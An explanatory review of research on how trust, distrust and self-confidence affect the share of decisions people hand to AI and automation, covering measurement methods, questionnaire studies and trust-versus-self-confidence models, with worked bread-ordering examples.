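# How trust and distrust raise and lower the share of decisions people delegate to AI

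## What delegation, trust and distrust mean and how they are measured

Delegating to an AI system means handing it a decision that a person could have made alone. People who use the same system repeatedly tend to hand over more decisions while it seems to do well and take some back when it seems to fail. Engineers and psychologists studied this first with autopilots and factory controllers, then with forecasting algorithms, and now with chatbots. Some of them model the share of decisions a person hands over as a continuous quantity that trust raises and distrust lowers. This model may be wrong, because the same changes could come from a single judgment that shifts over time, about whether the machine does the task better than the person does, or from habit or a deadline.

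Suppose a shop manager orders bread every morning and can either let forecasting software place the order or work out the number herself. In her first week, she lets the software order on one day out of five. By the fourth week, she lets it order on four. Then it badly overestimates demand on a rainy Tuesday, and the shop throws away forty loaves. The next week, she lets it order on only two days.

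### Attitude, act and share

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still draws on, defines trust more narrowly than everyday speech does, as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The manager is uncertain because she cannot know the day's demand in advance, and vulnerable because unsold bread costs her money. Reliance is her behavior, either letting the software order or changing her own figure to match its forecast. Researchers can observe reliance in the ordering system's records, but they have to ask about trust.

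Her delegation level, p, is the share of comparable decisions, from 0 to 1, that she hands to the AI in a given period. It rose from 0.2 to 0.8, then fell to 0.4. A single morning has no delegation level because she either hands over that morning's order or keeps it.

People's trust in a machine does not always match their use of it. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe people who say they trust an AI system but don't use it, and people who call AI untrustworthy but revise their moral judgements on its advice. Time pressure can also lead to delegation, as when a manager who is running late lets the software place an order without trusting it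 any more than before.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores for reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations. The scores therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425² ≈ 0.18), which makes a questionnaire a weak but somewhat useful substitute for p.

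Distrust is the expectation that the AI will fail or mislead. Researchers disagree about whether it is a separate attitude or the low end of the trust scale. Lee and See use "distrust" in a second sense, to mean trust that falls short of the machine's capabilities, so a person could have a fairly good opinion of an excellent system and still count as distrusting it.

### From a yes or no to a number

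The simplest way to turn single choices into a graded quantity is to count them. If the manager lets the software order on k of n comparable mornings, the share she delegates is p = k/n. The mornings must be comparable because a week full of public holidays, when she always orders for herself, would lower p without any change in her view of the software. The share also varies more by chance when n is small. Suppose her inclination to delegate stays fixed at 0.6 and each choice is independent of the others. Over five mornings, the observed share has a standard deviation of about 0.22 (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 5), so a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 in one week could be chance. Over a hundred mornings, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.05. Laboratory studies fall between these two sample sizes. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju,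 2026) collected 7,200 yes-or-no choices from 240 people, or thirty each.

Some automation, such as cruise control, runs continuously, so there are no separate decisions to count. Researchers instead measure the fraction of time the person keeps it switched on. If they compute this fraction over the whole session so far, it changes gradually even when the person's behavior changes abruptly. For example, if a driver keeps the automation on for five minutes and then off for five, the running fraction is 1 at the halfway point and falls gradually to 0.5 by the end, although the fraction over the last minute alone is 0. Researchers looking for inertia, the tendency of trust or delegation to lag behind changes in the AI's performance, have to rule out this averaging effect first.

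A slider from 0 to 100 measures delegation without counting decisions. Depending on the instructions, a setting of 60 might commit a manager to handing over 60 of her next 100 orders, blend two forecasts in that proportion, or only record how willing she feels to delegate. The last is closer to a questionnaire answer than to behaviour. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, also measured stated preferences, but on a coarser scale with four steps from "human only" to "AI only". They collected about a thousand responses on 100 tasks, from cleaning a house to breaking up with a partner. Trust was the factor most closely correlated with the preferred step, but the average preference did not reach full automation for any task. The tasks were imagined, and participants did not experience the consequences of their choices.

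For numerical estimates there is a finer instrument. The person gives a first answer, sees the advice, and gives a final answer. Psychologists call the set-up a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) gives the most common measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the manager first writes down 100 loaves, the software advises 140, and she settles on 130, she has moved 30 loaves out of a possible 40, so the weight is 30/40 = 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had moved to 140. If she had gone past the advice to 150, the formula would give 1.25, and if she had moved away from it to 90, it would give −0.25. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, follow the usual practice of trimming values above 1 to 1 and values below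 0 to 0. If her first answer matches the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

Logg and colleagues note that people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way towards advice, although someone who receives the estimate of one randomly chosen person would usually do best to go halfway. In one of their experiments, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and were then given an estimate of 163 pounds. Those who believed that the estimate came from an algorithm moved an average of 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for those who believed that it came from other people. Both groups received the same estimate, so the difference reflects how they treated its source.

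An average of this measure can hide differences in how people use advice. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three advice-taking studies, including that of Logg and colleagues, and found that the distribution of weights in each had three peaks. People also differed in whether they tended to choose between their own answer and the advice or to average the two. A mean weight of 0.5 could therefore describe a group in which everybody gives the two answers equal weight, or one in which half the people ignore the advice and half adopt it fully. A model of gradual adjustment fits the first group much better than the second.

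The method of averaging also affects the measured weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a weight of 0.38 for advice from a company's AI when each participant counts equally. It notes that pooling all the rounds in one regression gives more influence to rounds where the advice is far from the first answer. Suppose that on a second morning the software recommends 4 loaves more than the manager's first answer, and she does not change it. The plain average of her two weights, 0.75 and 0, is 0.375, while the pooled least-squares estimate is 1,200/1,616, or about 0.74.

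A weight of 0.75 also differs from a delegation level of 0.75. Someone who moves three quarters of the way toward the software's advice on every order still helps decide all of them, while someone who lets the software place three orders in four has no part in deciding those three.

### Handing over before, adopting after

The manager can delegate before seeing a forecast, or look at the forecast and then adopt it. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) offered participants both options in an experiment with a simulated lemonade stand. One button, "Take Advice", switched their order to the number the adviser had just shown them. Another, "Decide for me", let the algorithm choose how many cups to make without showing the participant its recommendation.

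There are good reasons to expect delegation and weight of advice to move differently. People who delegate in advance can judge only the system's general record, while people who have seen its answer can judge that answer and reject an absurd one without thinking any worse of the system. Delegating also saves the work of deciding, whereas reading advice adds to it. After the bad Tuesday, the manager might stop letting the software place orders but still consult it every morning. Her delegation level would then drop to 0 while her weight of advice hardly changed.

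Agreement also makes reliance hard to measure. If a person has already written 100 and the software then suggests the same number, a tally of matching answers counts this as reliance, although the advice changed nothing. Some researchers therefore count only the rounds where the person and the AI disagree at first, and record how often the person switches. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work finding that people also examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

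The evidence that the two differ in practice is weaker than the argument that they should. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) compared people who could take price recommendations from an algorithm with people who could outsource pricing to it. Adoption was higher for recommendations. It began high and fell over repeated games, particularly under outsourcing. But both groups made the choice at the start of each game, so the contrast concerns how much control they kept more than whether they had seen an answer. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured requests for advice separately from use of it, scoring use by how similar the text of the participant's submitted plan was to the AI's plan. Among people who had asked for advice, 53% of submissions were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 5% among people who had declined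 it. People with more self-confidence, which several models weigh against trust, asked for advice less often and also copied it less, so the two measures moved together in this study.

Researchers do not agree on what to call these acts. Biswas and colleagues distinguish delegation from consultation, but they count accepting an answer that the AI has already proposed as delegation, which is adopting advice in the terms used above. Most experiments study adopting advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them had people make the decision in several steps. A finding about "delegation" may therefore be weak evidence of what people do when they hand over a decision without first seeing the AI's answer.

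### Three meanings of drift

In models of a moving delegation level, drift is the average change in p from one period to the next, given where p stands now. If people who currently hand over 60% of their decisions hand over 63% a week later on average, the drift at p = 0.6 is +0.03 per week. Individuals may move either way. A model with two opposing forces splits this number into a push, which it attributes to trust, and a pull, which it attributes to distrust:

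drift = push − pull

When push and pull are equal, p stops changing on average and is at equilibrium. A push of 0.05 against a pull of 0.02 gives a drift of +0.03, but so does a push of 0.03 with no pull, so weekly shares alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires evidence on what people do after a success and, separately, after a failure. Even then, a single opinion of the AI, updated after each outcome, could produce both responses.

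Psychologists who model single choices use "drift" differently. In their models, evidence for one option builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses, and the drift rate is the average speed of that build-up. It applies to the three seconds in which the manager hesitates over the button, rather than to the increase over a month in how often she presses it.

In everyday use, "drift" can also mean an unnoticed slide in habits, as when she gradually stops checking the software's orders. Such a slide need not change p, since she could hand over four mornings in five all year while checking less and less until she stops. She could also raise p deliberately, after going through the sales records every Friday, without any slide in habits. From here on, "drift" alone means the average rate of change over many decisions, while the build-up of evidence within a choice and the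 slide in habits keep their full names.

### Why more trust is not better in itself

A person over-relies on AI by accepting wrong advice and under-relies by rejecting correct advice. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define over-reliance more broadly to include delegating when delegation is undesirable. The broader definition is needed to cover personal advice, which can't be checked against a set of correct answers.

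Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on the AI and how good the AI is. It sounds as though p should simply equal the AI's accuracy, but this is mistaken. Suppose that the software gets the order right on 80% of mornings and the manager on 60%, and that she picks the mornings to hand over at random. Her expected success rate is then

p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × 0.6

At p = 0.8 this gives 76%, and at p = 1 it gives 80%, so she would do better to delegate every order. If she is instead right on 90% of mornings, p = 0.8 gives 82% and ordering for herself every day gives 90%, so the same rise in trust that helps in the first case harms her here.

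Random choice is also a poor way to delegate. Over 100 mornings, the manager who delegates on 80 chosen at random will on average accept 16 wrong orders and reject 16 right ones. If she could tell good forecasts from bad, she might keep p at 0.8 and avoid both mistakes. Raees and Papangelis find that researchers increasingly treat this ability to discriminate case by case as central to appropriate reliance, and they report that trust questionnaires do not reveal it. Lee and See use related terms for trust itself. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, and when it is low, it looks much like inertia.

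We therefore can't tell whether a rise in p is good or bad without knowing how well the AI and the person each perform. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) makes the same point about usage data in general. Use or delegation alone doesn't show whether trust is well calibrated, and designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than maximum trust. Irlenbusch adds that some people refuse on principle, for instance because they want to keep their own agency. A manager who places the Saturday order herself because she thinks the job is hers to do has not necessarily misjudged the software.

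## Questionnaire studies of whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Dividing drift into a push from trust and a pull from distrust assumes that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. If distrust is only a low level of trust, the push and the pull are the same quantity. Scholars have debated whether the two are separate for some forty years, mostly in relations between people. Researchers have tested the question for machines mainly with questionnaires, which measure what people think of a system rather than how much they delegate to it.

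### One attitude or two

On the one-scale view, trust and distrust are opposite ends of a line, so a manager who comes to trust her software more must distrust it less. *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust* (Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki, 2017) describes two versions of this view. Some writers treat any absence of trust as distrust, while others leave a neutral range in the middle of the line, where a person neither trusts nor distrusts. In the second version, the manager could stop trusting the software after the forty wasted loaves without starting to expect it to fail again.

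Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, proposed instead that both attitudes can exist at once within the same relationship. As Guo and colleagues describe the proposal, trust concerns what a person hopes for and distrust concerns what a person fears. A baker might be confident both that a flour merchant will deliver on time and that he will overcharge. If the two attitudes have different causes, whatever rebuilds trust may leave distrust in place, just as punctual deliveries would not stop the baker from checking the invoices.

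The sociologist Niklas Luhmann gave a reason to think that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Both help people act when they cannot foresee the outcome, but trust lets them put bad outcomes out of mind and take the risk, while distrust makes them dwell on bad outcomes and take precautions. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) summarises his argument and also cites brain-imaging research that links trust to areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. The imaging research supports the distinction less than it seems to, because different brain areas could also respond to the two ends of one scale.

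Researchers disagree about whether trust and distrust are opposites. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis argued in 2007 that if they are, treating them as separate constructs adds little. That is true, but it doesn't show that they are opposites. Researchers also disagree about which view is more common. Guo and colleagues found that most earlier studies treated the two as opposites, while Scharowski and colleagues quote a claim that most trust theorists now consider them separate.

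### A questionnaire built from words

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, noticed that earlier researchers had assumed without checking that trust and distrust were opposites. They set out to test this assumption, and in the process built the questionnaire that researchers now use most often to measure trust in AI. Later researchers usually cite the 2000 journal version, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury.

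Jian and colleagues compiled 96 words related to trust, such as "loyalty" and "deception", with help from seven graduate students of linguistics or English. Then 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or, in separate groups, to distrust. Some groups had machines in mind, some had people, and some had no particular target. Words that scored high for trust tended strongly to score low for distrust. For machines, the average trust and distrust ratings correlated at −0.95 across the words. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites and that one questionnaire could measure both.

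That conclusion goes beyond the experiment. Each data point was the average rating of a word, and no participant judged a particular machine. The word "tender" would probably score high for love and low for hate, yet people can love and hate the same person. The correlation is good evidence that the two words have opposite meanings in English, but poor evidence that people who trust a given machine more also distrust it less.

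Finally, thirty people rated how similar 30 of the words were, two at a time. Jian and colleagues grouped the words by these ratings and turned the groups into twelve statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, including "The system is reliable" and "I am confident in the system". Some researchers reverse the answers to the five distrust statements, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all twelve into one trust score. Others average the distrust and trust statements separately.

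Reviewers for George Mason University's HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, point out that participants rated words and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements. Jian and colleagues called the scale a proposal. They suggested validating it by making a machine gradually worse and checking whether people's scores fell along with their reliance.

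### One factor or two

Researchers use factor analysis to find the smallest number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among people's answers to many questions. One factor would be enough if the twelve statements all measured a single attitude, but the analysis would need two if trust and distrust varied partly independently.

Spain and colleagues in 2008 and Perrig and colleagues in 2023 had already found two factors. For their later test, Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. In one video the system worked properly, and in the other it failed. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants rated the twelve statements after each video, which gave 2,970 sets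 of answers.

The table gives three standard measures of how well each model fits. RMSEA and SRMR are two measures of how far a model's predictions are from the observed answers, so lower is better. CFI measures how much a model improves on one in which the answers are unrelated, so higher is better.

| Measure | Threshold for good fit | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
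| SRMR | 0.08 or below | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or above | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model misses all three thresholds. The two-factor model meets two but misses the RMSEA threshold by a wide margin, so it describes the answers better, but not very well. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately and never combine them.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found a similar split using written scenarios about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant and a medical app. An analysis of 270 people's answers pointed to two factors. In a further sample of 270, a two-factor model had adequate to good fit, although they compared it only with another two-factor model and not with a one-factor model. In the first sample, the statement about being wary was tied to both factors about equally (0.40 and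 0.48), which makes the division less clear because wariness is close to what people ordinarily mean by distrust. In the second sample, the model fitted better with that statement among the distrust items. Unlike the other team, McGrath and colleagues averaged all twelve statements into one trust score despite finding two factors, and they consider the scale fit for measuring trust in AI because people answered its items so consistently.

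The strength of the correlation between trust and distrust scores matters more than the number of factors. In Scharowski and colleagues' data, the correlation was −0.70, so trust accounted for about half of the variation in distrust (0.70² = 0.49). Measurement error explains little of the gap from −1, since correcting for the published reliability of the two scores brings the correlation only to about −0.77. Much of the −0.70 correlation comes from the contrast between working and failing systems. Removing the differences between the four videos' published averages leaves a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

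The averages, however, changed as they would if distrust were the opposite of trust. Average trust was 2.57 points lower for the failing chatbot than for the working one, and average distrust was 2.50 points higher. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. The evidence that trust and distrust are independent therefore comes mainly from differences among people who watched the same video, and those differences also reflect people's habits in answering questionnaires.

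### The trouble with negative wording

All five distrust statements are unfavourable to the system, and all seven trust statements are favourable. People who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on both sets. People who misread or skip over unfavourable statements will give answers to those five that don't match the rest. Either tendency could produce a second factor even if trust and distrust are a single attitude. The original form lists the five distrust statements first, which may make this worse.

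Neither team can rule this out. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that unfavourable wording has distorted the apparent structure of questionnaires on usability and on the look of websites. They reply that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, whereas there were none for a similar split in the look of websites. This is a fair reason to keep two scores, but if a theory is needed to interpret the two factors, they can't also count as strong evidence for it.

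The two-factor model's better fit also doesn't settle whether distrust is the opposite of trust. Suppose people have one attitude, and the wording of the five distrust statements also affects their answers to all five. A model built on these assumptions will always fit at least as well as the two-factor model, because the two-factor model is a special case of it.

Scharowski and colleagues also cite mood as evidence that distrust is not simply the reverse of trust. If it were, each kind of feeling should correlate about as strongly with trust as with distrust, in opposite directions. Instead, positive feelings while watching correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust but −0.32 with trust. However, the mood questionnaire also has favourable and unfavourable items, and people who readily agree with favourable items of any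 kind would help to produce this mismatch.

The two factors might also reflect what the statements are about. Several distrust statements are about deceit or harm, while most of the trust statements are about performance, so people could be separating honesty from competence. The item "The system has integrity" is some evidence against this, because it sounds like a statement about honesty yet grouped with the trust statements in McGrath and colleagues' first sample. But people may take a machine's "integrity" to mean that it is soundly built.

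Researchers would have to vary attitude and wording independently to separate their effects. They could add unfavourable statements about a lack of trust, such as "I would not count on this system", and favourable statements about a lack of distrust, such as "I have nothing to fear from this system", and shuffle the order. If answers grouped by whether the statements concerned trust or distrust, that would support the view that the two are separate attitudes. If they grouped by whether the statements were favourable or unfavourable, that would support the wording explanation.

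An event that changed one score but not the other would be even better evidence that trust and distrust are separate. The videos could not provide this because their failures were serious enough to change both scores. The chatbot got even basic questions wrong, and the car put a pedestrian in danger. Scharowski and colleagues cite research on websites in which some features affected trust and others affected distrust. For AI, they propose testing whether high distrust predicts people's reliance better than low trust does. If distrust did not improve the prediction, there would be little reason to include it in a model of delegation, even if people's questionnaire answers distinguished it from low trust.

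### Trusting and distrusting the same system

Scharowski and colleagues describe someone who has seen a chatbot write good poems but give inaccurate scientific references. This person happily uses it for poems but double-checks every reference. The bread manager could do the same by accepting the software's orders on dry days and checking them when rain is forecast. Scharowski and colleagues consider high trust combined with high distrust the best combination in this case, because each attitude matches what the system can do.

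A defender of the one-scale view can describe the same behaviour as high trust for poems and low trust for references, with one number per task and no separate attitude of distrust. This is harder when both attitudes bear on the same decision. Suppose the manager's software comes from her flour supplier. She has found it forecasts demand better than she does, but she suspects it adds a few loaves to every order so that she buys more flour. She lets it place the order every morning and then reads through each one. Her delegation level is 1 even though she is wary of the software.

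Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in an AI's performance from trust in its morality, and note that a system can be highly capable but deceptive. Under this distinction, the manager would have high trust of one kind and low trust of the other. Describing her attitude therefore takes more than one number, but the second number could measure another kind of trust rather than distrust.

Whichever view is right, a single averaged score loses information. After the distrust answers are reversed, someone who rates every trust and distrust statement 6 gets (7 × 6 + 5 × 2)/12 ≈ 4.3. A newcomer who has no basis for either attitude and rates everything 2 gets (7 × 2 + 5 × 6)/12 ≈ 3.7. Both scores are near the midpoint of 4, although the first person has strong views and the newcomer has hardly any. McGrath and colleagues also developed a shorter questionnaire from the three statements that performed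 best statistically, all of them favourable. It would detect the manager's suspicion only if that lowered her trust.

Distrust can also be useful. Scharowski and colleagues cite the argument that if an AI system is untrustworthy, it may be better for people to actively distrust it than merely not to trust it, and that explanations of AI should help them do so. Guo and colleagues list several benefits of distrust for organisations, including that it limits exploitation and helps people notice unusual circumstances. Distrust also has drawbacks, such as the time people spend on monitoring. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measured distrust.

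### One number or two in a model

If trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, a model of delegation needs one number, T, which rises with good experience and falls, perhaps faster, with bad experience. If the scale has a neutral range in the middle, the modeller also has to specify how much people delegate in that range.

On the two-attitude view, the model needs a second number, D, which has its own causes and changes at its own rate. A week of accurate forecasts might raise the manager's T without changing her D. One padded order might raise her D overnight, and D might then take months to fall.

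In the simplest version, T and D both run from 0 to 1, the push is a × T and the pull is b × D, where a and b are positive constants:

drift = aT − bD

If distrust is exactly the reverse of trust, then D = 1 − T, and the equation becomes

drift = (a + b)T − b

Trust, T, is the only variable left. Delegation rises on average when T is above b/(a + b) and falls when T is below it. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the turning point is two thirds. The upward push and downward pull on delegation are then two parts of a single quantity that changes sign at the turning point.

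The averages from the videos are consistent with this reduced model, since distrust rose by almost exactly as much as trust fell. The differences among people who watched the same video could justify keeping D, unless wording caused them. Participants saw each system only once, so their answers give no information about whether trust and distrust change at different speeds. A modeller who wants to keep D needs repeated measurements in which distrust and delegation change together, without an equal and opposite change in trust.

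## Models that weigh trust in the machine against confidence in oneself

A person can take decisions back from a machine without trusting it any less. For example, if the bread manager gets better at reading the weather, she may place more orders herself. A model that includes only her opinion of the software, whether as one number or as separate scores for trust and distrust, can't explain this. In the 1990s, researchers studying factory operators therefore added self-confidence, a person's belief in their ability to do the task without the machine. They proposed that operators hand over control when their trust in the machine exceeds their self-confidence, and take it back when the reverse is true.

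### Operators in a simulated dairy

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, had people run a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, later rebuilt the simulation. A pump sends raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk heated to 70 to 85 degrees Celsius counts as finished. The plant discards hotter milk as burnt and sends cooler milk back to the vat. Operators try to finish as much milk as possible without letting the vat run empty. They set the heating by hand but can either type in a pump rate or let an automatic controller choose one.

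Muir and Moray introduced faults into the pump, its display or both. In Jieun Lee's version, which follows their design, a faulty pump either ran 10% above its target or varied randomly around it. A faulty display either showed a rate 10% too high or added random error to the true rate. Each part could also work properly, so the three pump states and three display states gave nine versions of the plant.

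Muir and Moray found that use of the automation correlated strongly and positively with trust in it. Trust depended mostly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of that component, but not to other components. Operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more, so those with high trust probably had fewer chances to notice a new fault.

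John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested whether self-confidence helped explain what operators did. He had operators of a similar plant rate their trust in its automatic controllers and their confidence in running it by hand. In the first of four experiments, both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials, and trust recovered slowly. In a related experiment by Lee and Moray, which Jieun Lee summarises, trust partly recovered while the fault was still present but did not return to its earlier level.

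In his second experiment, John Lee modelled how much operators used three automatic controllers. His model combined their trust and self-confidence over time with each operator's bias, and it accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use. Trust and self-confidence do not explain all of that. Gao and Lee (2006) note in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* that use of the automation also depended on previous use in the 1994 journal article with the same title as Lee's study. If people tend to keep doing what they were doing, their past behaviour predicts their present behaviour well, whatever their attitudes.

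According to Gao and Lee, the 1994 article found that operators tended to use full automatic control when their trust in the automation exceeded their self-confidence, and full manual control when it was lower. They seldom mixed the two within a trial.

Operators did not always follow this rule. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, examined what operators did before severe accidents in the simulated plant. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators switched to manual control. When disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic control, and most persisted with manual control even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Switching on the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort doesn't explain their reluctance. Lee and Moray attribute it to a bias towards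 persisting with manual control. However, operators struggling with manual control had to judge whether the automation would do better, while those whose automation had stopped working had only one option left.

Jieun Lee's data give the rule only weak support. Ten engineering students ran all nine versions of the plant without a crash, giving 90 sessions. The pump was on automatic for an average of 31% of the time in the 33 sessions where a student's trust exceeded their self-confidence, compared with 25% in the 49 sessions where self-confidence was higher. The correlation between trust and automatic use was only 0.09, which is not statistically significant. It was 0.31 in an earlier experiment with nine other students, but three of those students always ran the pump by hand and three always left it on automatic, so their use did not vary with their trust.

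This was also a hard test for the rule. Students' trust and self-confidence tended to rise and fall together (correlation 0.59), so the gap between them may often have been too small to affect behaviour. The faults also affected how the pump responded to its target, so manual control may not have avoided them.

### Belief, trust and preference

Gao and Lee wrote equations for the comparison between trust and self-confidence. They started from decision field theory, a psychological model of how a person makes a single choice. As the person deliberates, their attention moves between possible outcomes, and each thought adds to the preference for one option or the other. The person chooses when the preference crosses a threshold.

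In their illustration, relying on the automation loses 500 points if the automation has a fault and gains 500 if the manual controls have one. Manual control gains 200 if the automation has a fault and loses 200 if the manual controls do. Suppose an operator values points at face value and gives a share w of her attention to the possibility of an automation fault. The average advantage of automatic over manual control is then

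[−500w + 500(1 − w)] − [200w − 200(1 − w)] = 700 − 1,400w

If she divides her attention equally, she has no preference on average. If she spends 60% of it on automation faults, she favours manual control by 140 points.

Plant operators make this choice over and over, and each choice affects what they see before the next one. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs that carry over between choices. While an operator can see how well the machine is doing, her belief about its capability, B, moves towards its true capability, C:

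B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n − 1) − B(n − 1)]

Here n counts time steps, and b₁ is at least 1 and is larger when the display is less informative. At each step, her belief moves all the way to the machine's last capability if b₁ is 1, and a tenth of the way if b₁ is 10.

While she can't see how the machine is doing, her belief returns towards its initial value, B(0):

B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₀) × [B(0) − B(n − 1)]

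The return is slower when b₀ is larger. Trust, T, then follows belief:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + noise

The constant s lies between 0 and 1. A small s gives trust a lot of inertia, and an s of 1 gives it none. Self-confidence, SC, follows an equation of the same form, with the operator's belief about her own manual skill in place of her belief about the machine. Her preference for automatic control is the difference between the two:

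P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

She switches to automatic control when P rises above a threshold θ, and to manual control when it falls below −θ. In between, she keeps whichever mode she is already using.

Combining the equations and leaving out the noise gives the change in preference at each step:

P(n) − P(n − 1) = s × [(belief about machine − belief about self) − P(n − 1)]

At each step, the operator's preference for using the machine moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the difference between how capable she thinks the machine is and how capable she thinks she is. This difference is positive when she rates the machine higher and negative when she rates herself higher, and her preference follows the same rule at the same speed in both cases. Becoming more confident in her own skill also lowers her preference for the machine, even if her trust in it doesn't change.

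Because s is the same in both directions, a failure can't lower trust faster than an equally large improvement raises it. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) avoids this restriction in a model of people who decide whether to follow a robot's advice about wearing heavy armour into a building. Trust is a hidden state, either low or high. The probability of switching between them depends partly on whether the robot's last recommendation was reliable or faulty, so people can lose trust more readily than they gain it. But the model doesn't include self-confidence, so it can't describe someone who stops following the robot because they have become better at the task.

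### A worked example

Suppose belief always equals the machine's capability and there is no noise. Let s be 0.2, trust start at 0.5, self-confidence stay at 0.6 and the threshold be 0.1. The operator then switches to automatic control when trust rises above 0.7 and back to manual when it falls below 0.5. She starts in manual control. The machine's capability is 0.8 for five steps and then drops to 0.4.

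| Step | Capability | Trust | Preference | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.500 | −0.100 | manual |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.560 | −0.040 | manual |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.608 | 0.008 | manual |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.646 | 0.046 | manual |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.677 | 0.077 | manual |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.702 | 0.102 | automatic |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.641 | 0.041 | automatic |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.593 | −0.007 | automatic |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.554 | −0.046 | automatic |
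| 9 | 0.4 | 0.524 | −0.076 | automatic |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.499 | −0.101 | manual |

The operator switches late because her trust adjusts slowly to the machine's capability and because she waits until the gap between trust and self-confidence passes the threshold. Her trust exceeds her self-confidence from step 2, but she doesn't hand over control until step 5. After the machine gets worse, she leaves it on for four steps and takes over at the fifth. She would take over even later after a longer good record. If her trust had levelled off near 0.8 before the drop, it would have taken seven steps to fall below 0.5.

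Between 0.5 and 0.7, what she does depends on her history. Her trust is almost the same at steps 3 and 6, but she uses manual control at one and automatic at the other. A questionnaire given at those two steps would therefore show almost no difference in trust. A weak correlation between trust and use, like Jieun Lee's, thus does not refute the model. But the model is also harder to test, since a weak correlation could mean either that the model is wrong or that the threshold is wide.

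A wide threshold can also keep an operator on the wrong setting. Suppose the machine's capability drops to 0.55 instead of 0.4, which makes it slightly worse than she believes herself to be. Her trust then settles at 0.55 and never falls below 0.5, so she leaves the automation on indefinitely.

Automatic control is on for five of the ten steps, so her delegation level p over the whole period is 0.5, although either she or the machine has full control at each step. In this model, p only summarises a series of all-or-nothing choices, whereas in some other models the delegation level itself changes.

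### How closely the simulations match behaviour

Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who had run a simulated orange juice plant. The participants completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. Some heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. The second and third days each began with six trials without faults, followed by ten with faults that grew steadily worse. Half the participants had faults in automatic control before faults in manual control, and the rest had the reverse order.

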